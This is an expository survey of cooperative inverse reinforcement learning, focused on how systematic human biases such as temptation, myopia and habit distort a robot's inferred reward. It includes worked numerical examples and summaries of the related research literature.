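# Biased human behaviour as a source of reward error in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

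## How a robot infers a reward from human actions, and how a biased human misleads it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that has to help a human without knowing at first what the human wants. The literature calls the AI system a robot, even when it has no body. The robot watches the human act and infers from those actions which outcomes the human values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model because people are bad at writing their goals down. It repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely.

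Learning the goal from human behaviour avoids this kind of slip, but it makes the robot depend on how people act. People put things off, forget what they know and eat what they meant to avoid. When these errors are systematic, the robot can mistake them for preferences.

### Rewards, policies and inverse reinforcement learning

Tasks in this field are usually described as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and so defines good performance. A discount factor, gamma, reduces the weight of later rewards. If gamma is 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now is worth 8.1 today. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and its value is the expected total discounted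 reward from following it. The Q-value of an action is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, as defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), extracts a reward function from behaviour that is optimal for that function. Inferring a reward has advantages over copying the behaviour, because a reward function is shorter and transfers better to new situations. A record of one driver's turns at one junction is of little use in another town, but a reward for arriving soon without hitting anyone applies there too.

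Human behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward function. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything a person does. The true reward is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would single it out. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes no decision. If the human acts optimally, the robot can resolve more of it by watching them in enough different environments. A biased human creates a different kind of problem by not acting optimally.

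### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using plain inverse reinforcement learning to align a robot with a person. A robot that adopts the human's reward function as its own will learn in the morning that it wants coffee, when it should learn that the human does. The other fault is less obvious. Plain inverse reinforcement learning treats the human as someone who gets on with the task efficiently while the robot looks on, and a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making. They therefore turned the problem into a game for two players on the same side, and wrote it as a tuple:

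M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P_0, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each θ in Θ specifies what the human wants, and both players receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). P_0 is the joint probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. The game begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P_0. The robot knows P_0, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action.

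*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) illustrates the game with a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which. Theta is the recipe the human wants. At each step, each player may prepare one unit of an ingredient. Both receive a reward of 1 for making the right dish and 0 otherwise. If the human starts preparing tomatoes, the robot can infer that the human wants soup and help make it.

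Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a designer having to add either goal. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey that also gives the alternative name "assistance game", adds that the robot has less to gain from manipulating the human, because manipulation makes the human a less reliable source of information without changing the true reward.

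A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair reduces to a single-agent problem with a hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about theta, which is the probability it assigns to each possible value. The robot can discard the rest of the history, since this belief contains everything it has learned about the human, including anything it has got wrong.

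This best pair assumes that the two players coordinate perfectly in advance, so the human plays their half without mistakes. Malik and colleagues point out that the robot's half is then optimal only if the human always picks the optimal action, which people don't do. Their own method relaxes this requirement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow a coordination policy.

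Playing optimally in CIRL also differs from doing the task well alone. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth theta and a staple is worth 1 − theta. Suppose theta is 0.49. Two staples earn the human 1.02, while one of each earns 1.00. But if the human makes two staples, the robot concludes that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 in the first step to gain 4.1 in the second.

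They also ran simulations on a grid-navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. Demonstrations chosen to teach left the robot with less regret (the true reward it misses compared with the best policy) than demonstrations that maximised reward. An algorithm played the human in these runs, so the result concerns an ideal teacher.

A human who passes up reward may therefore be teaching the robot or making a mistake, but the game's optimal solution allows only for teaching. According to *AI Alignment*, Shah and colleagues (2020) objected to the emphasis on optimal joint play for this reason, and asked instead how a robot should best respond to the way humans actually behave. To respond well, the robot needs a model of that behaviour.

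### From actions to a belief about the reward

The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If it has seen the human take actions a_1 to a_n in states s_1 to s_n, then

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(a_1 | s_1, θ) × … × P(a_n | s_n, θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the robot's belief before it has seen anything. Each remaining factor is the probability that a human with reward parameter θ would act as this human did. These probabilities come from the human model, which is the robot's assumption about how likely each human action is under each possible reward. Someone has to choose this model, or a way of learning it, because the data do not supply it.

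Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave the update this form. They assumed that the person is trying to maximise reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, which is what allowed them to multiply the factors together as independent pieces of evidence. For the factors themselves they used an exponential function of the action's Q-value. This is the Boltzmann-rational human model:

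P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

The parameter beta sets how reliably the human picks the better action. If two actions differ in value by 1, the human chooses at random when beta is 0, picks the better one 73% of the time when beta is 1, and picks it more than 99% of the time when beta is 5. At any beta above 0, mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from people's comparisons of their outputs, still describes the Boltzmann model as the standard account of human choice, usually with one fixed beta for all the feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of what every action is worth. Such a person would know which action is best and still sometimes choose another. This is odd psychology,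 because real people often misjudge what the actions are worth.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for the mapping from a reward function to the behaviour a person shows in pursuing it, including the person's rationality and biases. The robot sees only the behaviour that the planner and reward produce together. Misspecification is a mismatch between the robot's model of the human and how the human really behaves. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the closely related causal entropy maximisation as the most common models in the field, and describes all three as misspecified for people.

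Some mismatch is thus certain. Whether it does any damage depends a good deal on the kind of mistake the human makes.

### Random error and systematic error

Random errors are equally likely on every occasion and have no shared cause. A systematic bias is a deviation from optimal action that recurs in the same direction in the same circumstances, so it does not average out. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate the difference with a person who walks to work. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A robot that knows the goal and uses the Boltzmann model will still predict route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because the model uses past actions only to infer the reward and so cannot account for habit.

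When the reward is unknown, the robot can attribute the habit to the reward. For example, a human chooses between a salad and a doughnut for lunch every day, and values the salad at 1 and the doughnut at 0. The robot considers two hypotheses, these values and the reverse, and starts with even odds. It assumes the human is Boltzmann-rational with beta = 1.

The robot expects a doughnut with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%, under the true hypothesis and e/(1 + e), about 73%, under the rival. The second probability is e (about 2.72) times the first, so each doughnut multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by e, and each salad divides them by e. After D doughnuts and S salads, the odds are e^(D − S).

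Suppose the human gives in to temptation and takes the doughnut 7 times in 10. The odds in favour of the wrong reward are e^(7 − 3) = e^4, or about 55 to 1, so the robot assigns a 98% probability to the human preferring doughnuts. More data at the same rate strengthens the error, and after 70 doughnuts in 100 lunches the odds are e^40, or about 2.4 × 10^17 to 1.

A human with the same values who actually is Boltzmann-rational with beta = 1 also eats doughnuts by mistake, about 27 times in 100. The evidence from 100 choices then favours the true reward by a factor of e^(73 − 27) = e^46. The errors do not mislead the robot, because its human model predicts errors at that rate.

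The tempted human errs more often than the model predicts, and always by choosing the doughnut. If the robot considers only these two hypotheses, it concludes that the doughnut is better once the human chooses it at more than half of all lunches. A milder weakness would leave the ranking correct but still distort the inferred difference in value. If the robot keeps beta at 1 but can consider any difference, it will infer from 40 doughnuts in 100 lunches that the salad is better by about 0.4, when the true figure is 1. From 70 in 100, it will infer that the doughnut is better by about 0.85.

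Checking the robot's predictions would not expose the mistake, because the wrong hypothesis predicts 73 doughnuts in 100, close to the 70 the human eats. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, raise the same worry about a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit: a model can predict the smoking well without identifying what the smoker values.

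The robot's help then leaves the human worse off than no help. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for a robot uncertain about the reward, given its belief, is to maximise the average reward under that belief. Because the robot assigns 98% probability to the wrong hypothesis, it serves a doughnut every day, whereas the human choosing alone had a salad at three lunches in ten.

A robot that also learns how error-prone the human is may still learn little about her reward. Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and she cares about finishing it, but she procrastinates until the last possible day. The robot assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise of unknown strength. An optimal person who wanted the paper done would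 start on day 1, so the robot treats each day of waiting as evidence that she does not care, and after six days it is very confident of that. When she finally does the work, the robot attributes all her behaviour to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to its starting value. Adjusting the noise level let the robot avoid a lasting false belief in this case, but it learned almost nothing from nine days of observation.

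In the lunch example, we stipulate the human's values, so we know which choices are mistakes. A robot in use has no such list of values, because nobody can observe a person's reward function directly. Researchers broadly agree that human errors are often systematic, but they disagree about how the robot should handle them. Some adjust the noise model, while others build particular biases into the human model or try to learn the human's planner from data. Another group treats any gap between the indicated reward and the true one as reward corruption, whatever its psychological cause. Others hope that the human and robot can correct the error together as they continue to interact, which is the approach closest to the original spirit of CIRL.

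## Treating human mistakes as random noise

The default approach keeps the Boltzmann-rational model and treats all human mistakes as its random noise. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed an optimal human instead. Under that assumption, if a human with a certain reward would never take an action, seeing the action once reduces the probability of that reward to zero, and no later evidence can restore it. The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability under every reward, so a robot can recover after seeing a mistake. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that several groups arrived at this model at about the same time from different motivations.

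The model has one parameter, beta, and once it is set, the robot can calculate the likelihood of any action from values that its planning algorithm already produces. The designer only has to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and needs no theory of temptation or forgetfulness. The same formula also covers evidence other than demonstrations. A person who compares two robot trajectories is choosing from a set of two, and a person who presses an emergency stop is choosing one moment from all those available. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still applies this formula to six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections.

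### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential form also has a principled justification. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each path a person might take by its features, such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns on a driver's route. The reward for a path ζ is the weighted sum θ·f_ζ, where f_ζ lists the path's feature totals and θ holds one weight per feature. Two drivers with the same average totals therefore earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

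A model of the driver should at least reproduce the average totals in the demonstrations, written f̃. The derivation holds these averages fixed, along with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Many distributions over paths satisfy both conditions, and some make particular paths more likely without any basis in the data. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Maximising entropy adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

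The standard method for maximising under constraints attaches a multiplier to each constraint. With multipliers θ for the features and λ for the total, setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0

The logarithm of the probability is thus a constant plus θ·f_ζ, so the probability itself is an exponential:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. The multipliers are the reward weights. Beta does not appear separately, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling beta.

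Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The overlap was 77.3% for a Boltzmann model applied one action at a time, as in Ramachandran and Amir's work, and 72.4% for a prediction based only on travel times.

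The 2008 derivation is exact only when actions have certain outcomes. If chance plays a part, a person can't choose a whole path in advance. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore measured the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far. They again held the average features fixed, took the probabilities of the next states as given, and maximised the sum of these uncertainties. The solution works backwards from the last step:

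Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over actions

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state and E is the expectation. Replacing the log-sum with a maximum gives the usual optimal planning algorithm, so the model describes a softened optimal planner. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that the model has the smallest worst-case prediction loss, given the average features and the probabilities of the next states.

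This argument is about what a modeller should assume when they know only the averages. It provides no evidence that people err at random, and a modeller who knows that certain errors recur knows more than the averages.

The match in average reward holds for a robot that samples its behaviour from the fitted model, but a robot that maximises the inferred reward may do worse than the human. For the tempted eater in the previous section, the first robot would serve a doughnut at seven lunches in ten and the second at every lunch. The 2010 paper describes a more favourable case, a simulated helicopter with quadratic costs, in which maximising the inferred reward never does worse than the demonstrations. In that example, the demonstrator's errors were random noise around good control.

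### Fitting beta to a person and a type of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues fitted beta to data instead of fixing it in advance. They gave the human a known reward to pursue, recorded the human's choices, and found the beta that made those choices most likely. If r(c) is the reward for option c and c_h is the option the human picked, the fitted value for one choice is

β̂ = argmax over β of [β r(c_h) − log Σ exp(β r(c))]

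When a person has made several choices, the robot adds up the bracketed terms and finds the beta that maximises the total. If there are two options whose rewards differ by 1, this beta is the natural logarithm of the number of better choices divided by the number of worse ones. A person who picks the better option nine times in ten has a beta of 2.2, and one who picks it six times in ten has a beta of 0.41. Each type of feedback gets its own beta, because steering a robot is often harder than judging which of two runs was better.

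The simulations used a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with an unknown reward for each of four colours. The robot fitted beta using five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then received five more about the unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues compared this robot with one that assumed a beta of 1 and an oracle that had the correct human model. They scored regret so that 0 matched the best policy and 1 was no better than acting at random. When the simulated human was Boltzmann-rational, the robot that fitted beta did about as well as the oracle. The robot that assumed a beta of 1 did much worse if the human was very noisy.

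Overestimating beta did more harm than underestimating it. If a mistake lowers the human's reward by Δ, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ), where β̂ is the assumed beta. For a mistake with Δ = 1, the limit is 37% when the assumed beta is 1 and 0.7% when it is 5, so a robot that assumes too high a beta can nearly rule out the true reward after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues also give a proof that, when the human is optimal, the true reward fits the data best at any assumed beta. The proof does not establish this because it omits the sum in the denominator of the likelihood, which also depends on the reward. The advice to guess low therefore rests on the simulations and the limit above.

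They then simulated systematic biases that the robot did not know about. One simulated human was myopic, discounting the future too heavily. Another had an "extremal" bias, giving too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. For a human with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with the fitted beta and 0.05 for the oracle. The standard errors were around 0.1, so these figures are rough, and the difference between fitted and oracle could be due to chance. Apart from their biases, these humans had a beta of exactly 1, the same as the default. With the default beta, the robot still overestimated how closely they would follow the optimal policy, because their biases caused additional errors.

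Fitting beta gave no improvement for a human who was too optimistic about the chances of good outcomes. The best beta varied from one reward to another, so calibration on known rewards transferred poorly. When the optimism was strong, the Boltzmann model could not reproduce the behaviour under any reward. When the human was severely myopic, the model could reproduce the behaviour closely, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so a good fit did not show that the robot had found the right reward.

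Beta also affects which questions a robot should ask. A robot that can choose its questions picks the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce its uncertainty about the reward the most. Demonstrations are the most informative at a high beta, since the human selects from every possible path, but at a low beta the robot learns more from comparisons, even when the human is equally noisy in both. A very noisy demonstrator will often do something that reveals little, whereas the robot can choose two revealing options for a comparison.

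In one simulation, the human had a beta of 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A robot that assumed 1 for all three chose poor questions, and correcting the beta it used to choose them made a large difference. In another simulation, the robot assumed 10 for all three when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. It still asked mostly for demonstrations, which were the human's most reliable feedback, but it treated them as more reliable than they were. Correcting the beta it used to interpret the answers mattered more in this case.

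A study with seven people gave similar results. Participants steered a marker across the grid at six moves a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if they pressed nothing. Fitting beta improved learning from these demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The evidence that fitting beta helped was strongest when the robot chose its own questions (p = 0.0001).

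The sample was only seven people, and their task, pursuing assigned scores with awkward controls, was very different from smoking or putting off a paper. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating people this way may be hard outside the laboratory, because they must adopt a reward that the robot already knows.

### What a single beta can absorb

In the lunch example, the odds in favour of the wrong reward after D doughnuts and S salads are e^(β(D − S)). A positive beta scales the exponent but can't change its sign, so it can't change which reward the robot favours. For the tempted eater, lowering beta from 1 to 0.1 makes the robot take 100 lunches instead of ten to become 98% sure of the wrong reward.

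Calibration on the same kind of choice would set this person's beta to 0, since no positive value predicts that they will usually choose the worse option. The robot would then learn nothing from the lunches. That is better than learning the wrong reward, but it doesn't help the human eat more salad. A negative beta would reverse the inference, but for every choice it covered, including those the human gets right.

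A single beta can fully correct a milder weakness. If the human takes the doughnut at 40 lunches in 100, calibration gives a beta of 0.41. The robot then infers the correct difference in value, 1, instead of the 0.4 it inferred with beta at 1. The correction works only where the temptation is equally strong. If the same person chooses between two soups with no temptation involved and a beta of 1, a robot using 0.41 will overestimate the difference in value between the soups by a factor of about 2.5.

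In tasks with many options, a better beta can change which reward fits best, as it did for the myopic humans. The correction comes from choices that still support the true reward, because lowering beta only reduces how heavily the apparent mistakes count against that reward.

### Near-identical options and consistent habits

Some faults of the noise model have nothing to do with beta. One arises when many options are nearly the same. Suppose a person can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two more routes almost identical to the one on the right lowers the probability of going left to 25%, although the walker probably doesn't care about the extra routes.

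Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, corrected this by dividing the exponential for each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are. Three near-copies then share roughly the probability of one path. They tested this correction on 77 people in an online route-choosing task. With one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. In a separate group, which had one good route on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% for this group and LESS predicted 47.5%. The 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

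The same fault distorts what a robot learns. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated path with many close neighbours, because it treats the path as one good choice among many, and too much from a path with few. In simulation, LESS inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model when the simulated human followed LESS, and worse when the human followed the Boltzmann model.

Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because nobody knew these people's true rewards, they measured whether the inferred reward stayed the same when the robot considered different samples of alternative paths. In a task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model for single demonstrations with samples of up to 100 paths, and no different with 300 or more. When the robot pooled everyone's demonstrations, the Boltzmann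 model was more consistent. Consistency is a weaker test than accuracy because the robot could infer the same wrong reward each time.

Habits, like that of the person who keeps walking to work by route A, are a more serious problem. Laidlaw and Dragan accounted for them by supposing that people choose a whole policy with noise, and then stick to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the value of policy π. Good policies are more likely, but a slightly bad one is quite possible, and a person who follows it will make the same error each time. The robot starts with this distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person, and predicts their next action from the policies that remain plausible. There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate a varied set of high-reward ones.

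They tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted human actions no better than random guessing. The policy version came close to a model trained on other recordings of human play, although it could learn only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. Robots trained with the policy version also played better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but they were tested with a simulated partner built from human data.

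The robot knew the reward in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the better predictions to improve reward inference too, but they did not test this. The lunch example gives an idea of what would happen. Let beta be 1 and gamma 0.9, so that eating the better lunch every day is worth 10 in total, and suppose the robot initially considers both rewards equally likely. A policy of taking the doughnut seven times in ten is worth 3 under the true reward and 7 under the wrong one. As the robot sees more lunches, it becomes certain of this habit. Their model counts the whole habit as one piece of evidence, so the odds in favour of the wrong reward settle at e^(7 − 3), about 55 to 1. Under the ordinary model, they grow without limit because each lunch counts as new evidence.

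### Letting the noise vary

Recent work keeps the exponential but adds structure to it. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single beta with a function of the state, so a person can be reliable in one situation and erratic in another. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts beta for each comparison, giving less weight to judgements that are likely to be biased. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests modelling a person as acting from habit with some probability and otherwise making a Boltzmann choice.

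*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* applies the Boltzmann formula to the human's current estimate of the reward and assumes that the estimate's average error shrinks to zero over time. This assumption suits a beginner who misjudges things at first, but not a person with a lasting weakness.

A varying beta can help in the case of the tempted eater. If beta is close to 0 whenever doughnuts are on offer, the robot ignores those lunches and learns what the human values from other meals. But someone first has to work out which choices involve temptation, and the noise model was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

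## Modelling known biases explicitly

Psychologists have described many systematic errors in human choice, some of them precisely enough to write down as formulas. A designer can build such a formula into the robot's model of the human, so that the likelihood of each action accounts for the bias. The robot then applies Bayes' rule as before. If it doesn't know how strong the bias is, it can infer the strength along with the reward.

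### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues took this approach to people who give in to temptation. Their model replaces the discount factor gamma with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r that is d steps away has a present value of

r / (1 + kd)

A larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose k is 1 and someone values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. When they set out, the café is 5 steps away and the doughnut shop is 3. The café is worth 10/6 = 1.67 to them and the doughnut 6/4 = 1.50, so they head for the café. Three steps later they are outside the doughnut shop, with the café still 2 steps away. The café is now worth 10/3 = 3.33 and the doughnut 6, so they go in and eat a doughnut.

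A fixed γ can't produce this reversal. The café is always 2 steps further away than the doughnut, so the ratio of its value to the doughnut's is 10γ²/6 at every distance. If γ is above about 0.77, the person always prefers the café, and if it is lower, they always prefer the doughnut.

Some people see the reversal coming and others don't. To represent both, Evans and colleagues defined the expected utility of an action recursively:

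EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U is the undiscounted reward, and a′ is the action the person expects to take next. A naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if their later self would share their present priorities. A sophisticated planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, which is how their later self will choose. Both act with Boltzmann noise.

In the example, the naive person walks towards the café and ends up with a doughnut. The sophisticated person foresees this and considers a detour around the shop. If the detour adds one step, the café is worth 10/7 = 1.43 at the outset, less than the doughnut's 1.50, so this person deliberately sets out for the doughnut. If the café's reward were 12 instead of 10, it would be worth 12/7 = 1.71 at the outset, and they would take the detour.

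The robot has to infer the person's values from such a walk. Suppose it can tell from the route that a naive person set out for the café, and then sees them stop for a doughnut. If k is 1 and the doughnut is worth 6, the café must be worth more than 9, or they would not have set out for it, and less than 18, or they would have resisted the doughnut. If k is 0.1, the range is 6.9 to 7.2, and if k is 2, it is 9.4 to 30. The café is worth more than the doughnut in every case, so the robot can learn the ranking without knowing k, but not the size of the difference.

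This inference depends on seeing the person choose at different times before the reward. The tempted eater in the earlier lunch example always chose with the doughnut in front of them, so an observer can't tell from those lunches alone whether they were impatient or liked doughnuts. Seeing what they order a week ahead could help distinguish the two, because a person whose only problem is impatience would order the salad.

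Evans and colleagues let the robot jointly infer the person's values, beliefs, impatience, noise level and type of planning. False beliefs give the robot another way to explain a strange route. In their example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. They may have taken it to avoid a doughnut shop, or because they wanted noodles and did not know the noodle shop was closed. The robot keeps both explanations and weighs them by how well they predict the route.

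The model was then given three walks by the same person, two ending in doughnuts and one taking the long route to the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

To check such inferences, they asked people to judge the same walks. A group of 120 participants who had already seen the walker choose the café twice gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Participants without that background more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference, and their three most common explanations were also the three that the model ranked highest. For the set of three walks, 54% of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so this result is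 compatible with an even split, and the model's 0.59 is also not far from 0.5.

The comparison shows that the model's inferences about temptation are similar to people's. It can't show that either set of inferences is correct, because the walkers were drawings with no preferences. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Biases as changes to the planning equation

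Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided this problem by simulating the human, so that they knew the true reward. They also wanted to compare many biases on equal terms. They started from the Bellman update, the calculation that an optimal planner repeats until the values stop changing:

V(s) ← max over actions of Σ P(s′) × [r + γV(s′)]

P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and r is the reward for that transition. Each kind of irrationality alters one part of this calculation.

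| Irrationality | Part that changes | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | the maximum over actions | an average in which an action of value x has weight exp(βx) |
| Illusion of control | P(s′) | P(s′) to the power n, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | P(s′) | P(s′) × exp(ω(r + γV(s′))), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Prospect bias (loss aversion) | r | log(1 + r) for a gain, −c log(1 − r) for a loss |
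| Extremal bias | the sum r + γV(s′) | the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) |
| Myopic discounting | γ | a smaller γ |
| Myopic value iteration | the number of updates | only h updates |
| Hyperbolic discounting | the discounted sum | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) |

With n = 2, a person under the illusion of control treats an 80% chance as 94%. An optimist with ω = 1 who faces two equally likely outcomes, worth 1 and 0, acts as if the better one had a 73% chance. With c = 2, a loss-averse person turns down an even bet to win 10 or lose 5, because the loss counts as 2 log 6 = 3.58 and the gain as only log 11 = 2.40.

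Chan and colleagues' hyperbolic formula differs from the one Evans and colleagues used. If the only reward is r after a delay of d, repeating the update gives a value V with 1/V = 1/r + kd. Two rewards that are always 2 steps apart therefore keep the same ranking at every distance. The formula discounts steeply at first and then more gently, but under it the person in the café example would never change their mind, so the results for this bias don't cover that kind of temptation.

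Chan and colleagues' first experiment used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried a reward, and each reward could take 4 values, which gave 64 possible reward functions. A simulated human with one kind of irrationality acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The robot had the correct model of that irrationality, including its strength, and used Bayes' rule to calculate its belief about the reward function. They scored this belief by its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true reward function, so lower is better.

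With enough data, every type of irrationality except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the robot learned more than it did from a rational human, although the researchers had expected the rational human to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 steps, the robot had learned the most from optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. An n of 0.1 is the reverse of an illusion of control, since the person treats an 80% chance as 53%.

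Chan and colleagues compared each type of irrationality at its best setting, so the comparison favours irrationality. Many other settings made inference worse, particularly the extreme ones. Their finding therefore shows what a bias can do at the right strength, and they did not choose those strengths to match measurements of people.

### Why a biased human can reveal more

Rational people with different rewards often do the same thing. In Chan and colleagues' second environment, a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it, a large reward lies beyond a hole and a smaller one is closer. The rational human always goes round the hole to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. A myopic human who looks 5 steps ahead takes the small reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so a robot that models the myopia can tell which value the small reward has.

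Mutual information measures this effect. If d is the planner, so that d(θ) is the policy a person with reward parameter θ follows, then

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

H(θ) is the entropy of the robot's initial belief about the reward, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the entropy that remains once the robot knows the person's whole policy. The difference is the most the robot can learn, on average, from that person's behaviour in that environment, whatever inference method it uses. It is large when different rewards lead to different policies.

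Chan and colleagues proved that a noisy person's policy can reveal the reward exactly in a case where a rational person's policy reveals nothing about it. Suppose one action earns θ, which may be any whole number from 1 to N, and the other earns 0. A rational person always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ, so θ can be worked out from their policy.

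The proof assumes that the robot knows the person's policy, but estimating a policy takes data. With β = 1, a person with θ = 9 picks the wrong action about once in 8,000 choices, and one with θ = 10 about once in 22,000, so a robot would have to watch a great many choices to tell them apart. It might not need to, because the first action is best in either case. Chan and colleagues reply that the exact value of θ can matter later, and give an example in which the robot needs it once the effects of the actions change.

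The third test was a driving simulation in which a car merges into a lane between two others. The four possible reward functions differed in how much weight they gave to keeping up speed. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead and replanned after each step, and the robot knew how many steps the driver planned. The robot's log loss was 0.690 for 3 steps, 0.824 for 5 and 1.383 for 7. A robot that considers the four rewards equally likely before seeing anything has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386. The robot therefore learned almost nothing from the driver that planned 7 steps ahead. It learned about as much from the driver that planned 3 steps ahead as it would by narrowing four possibilities to two.

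With 7 steps of foresight, the driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards. With 3 or 5 steps, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, so the bad driving helped reveal the driver's reward. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which resembles the deliberate teaching in CIRL.

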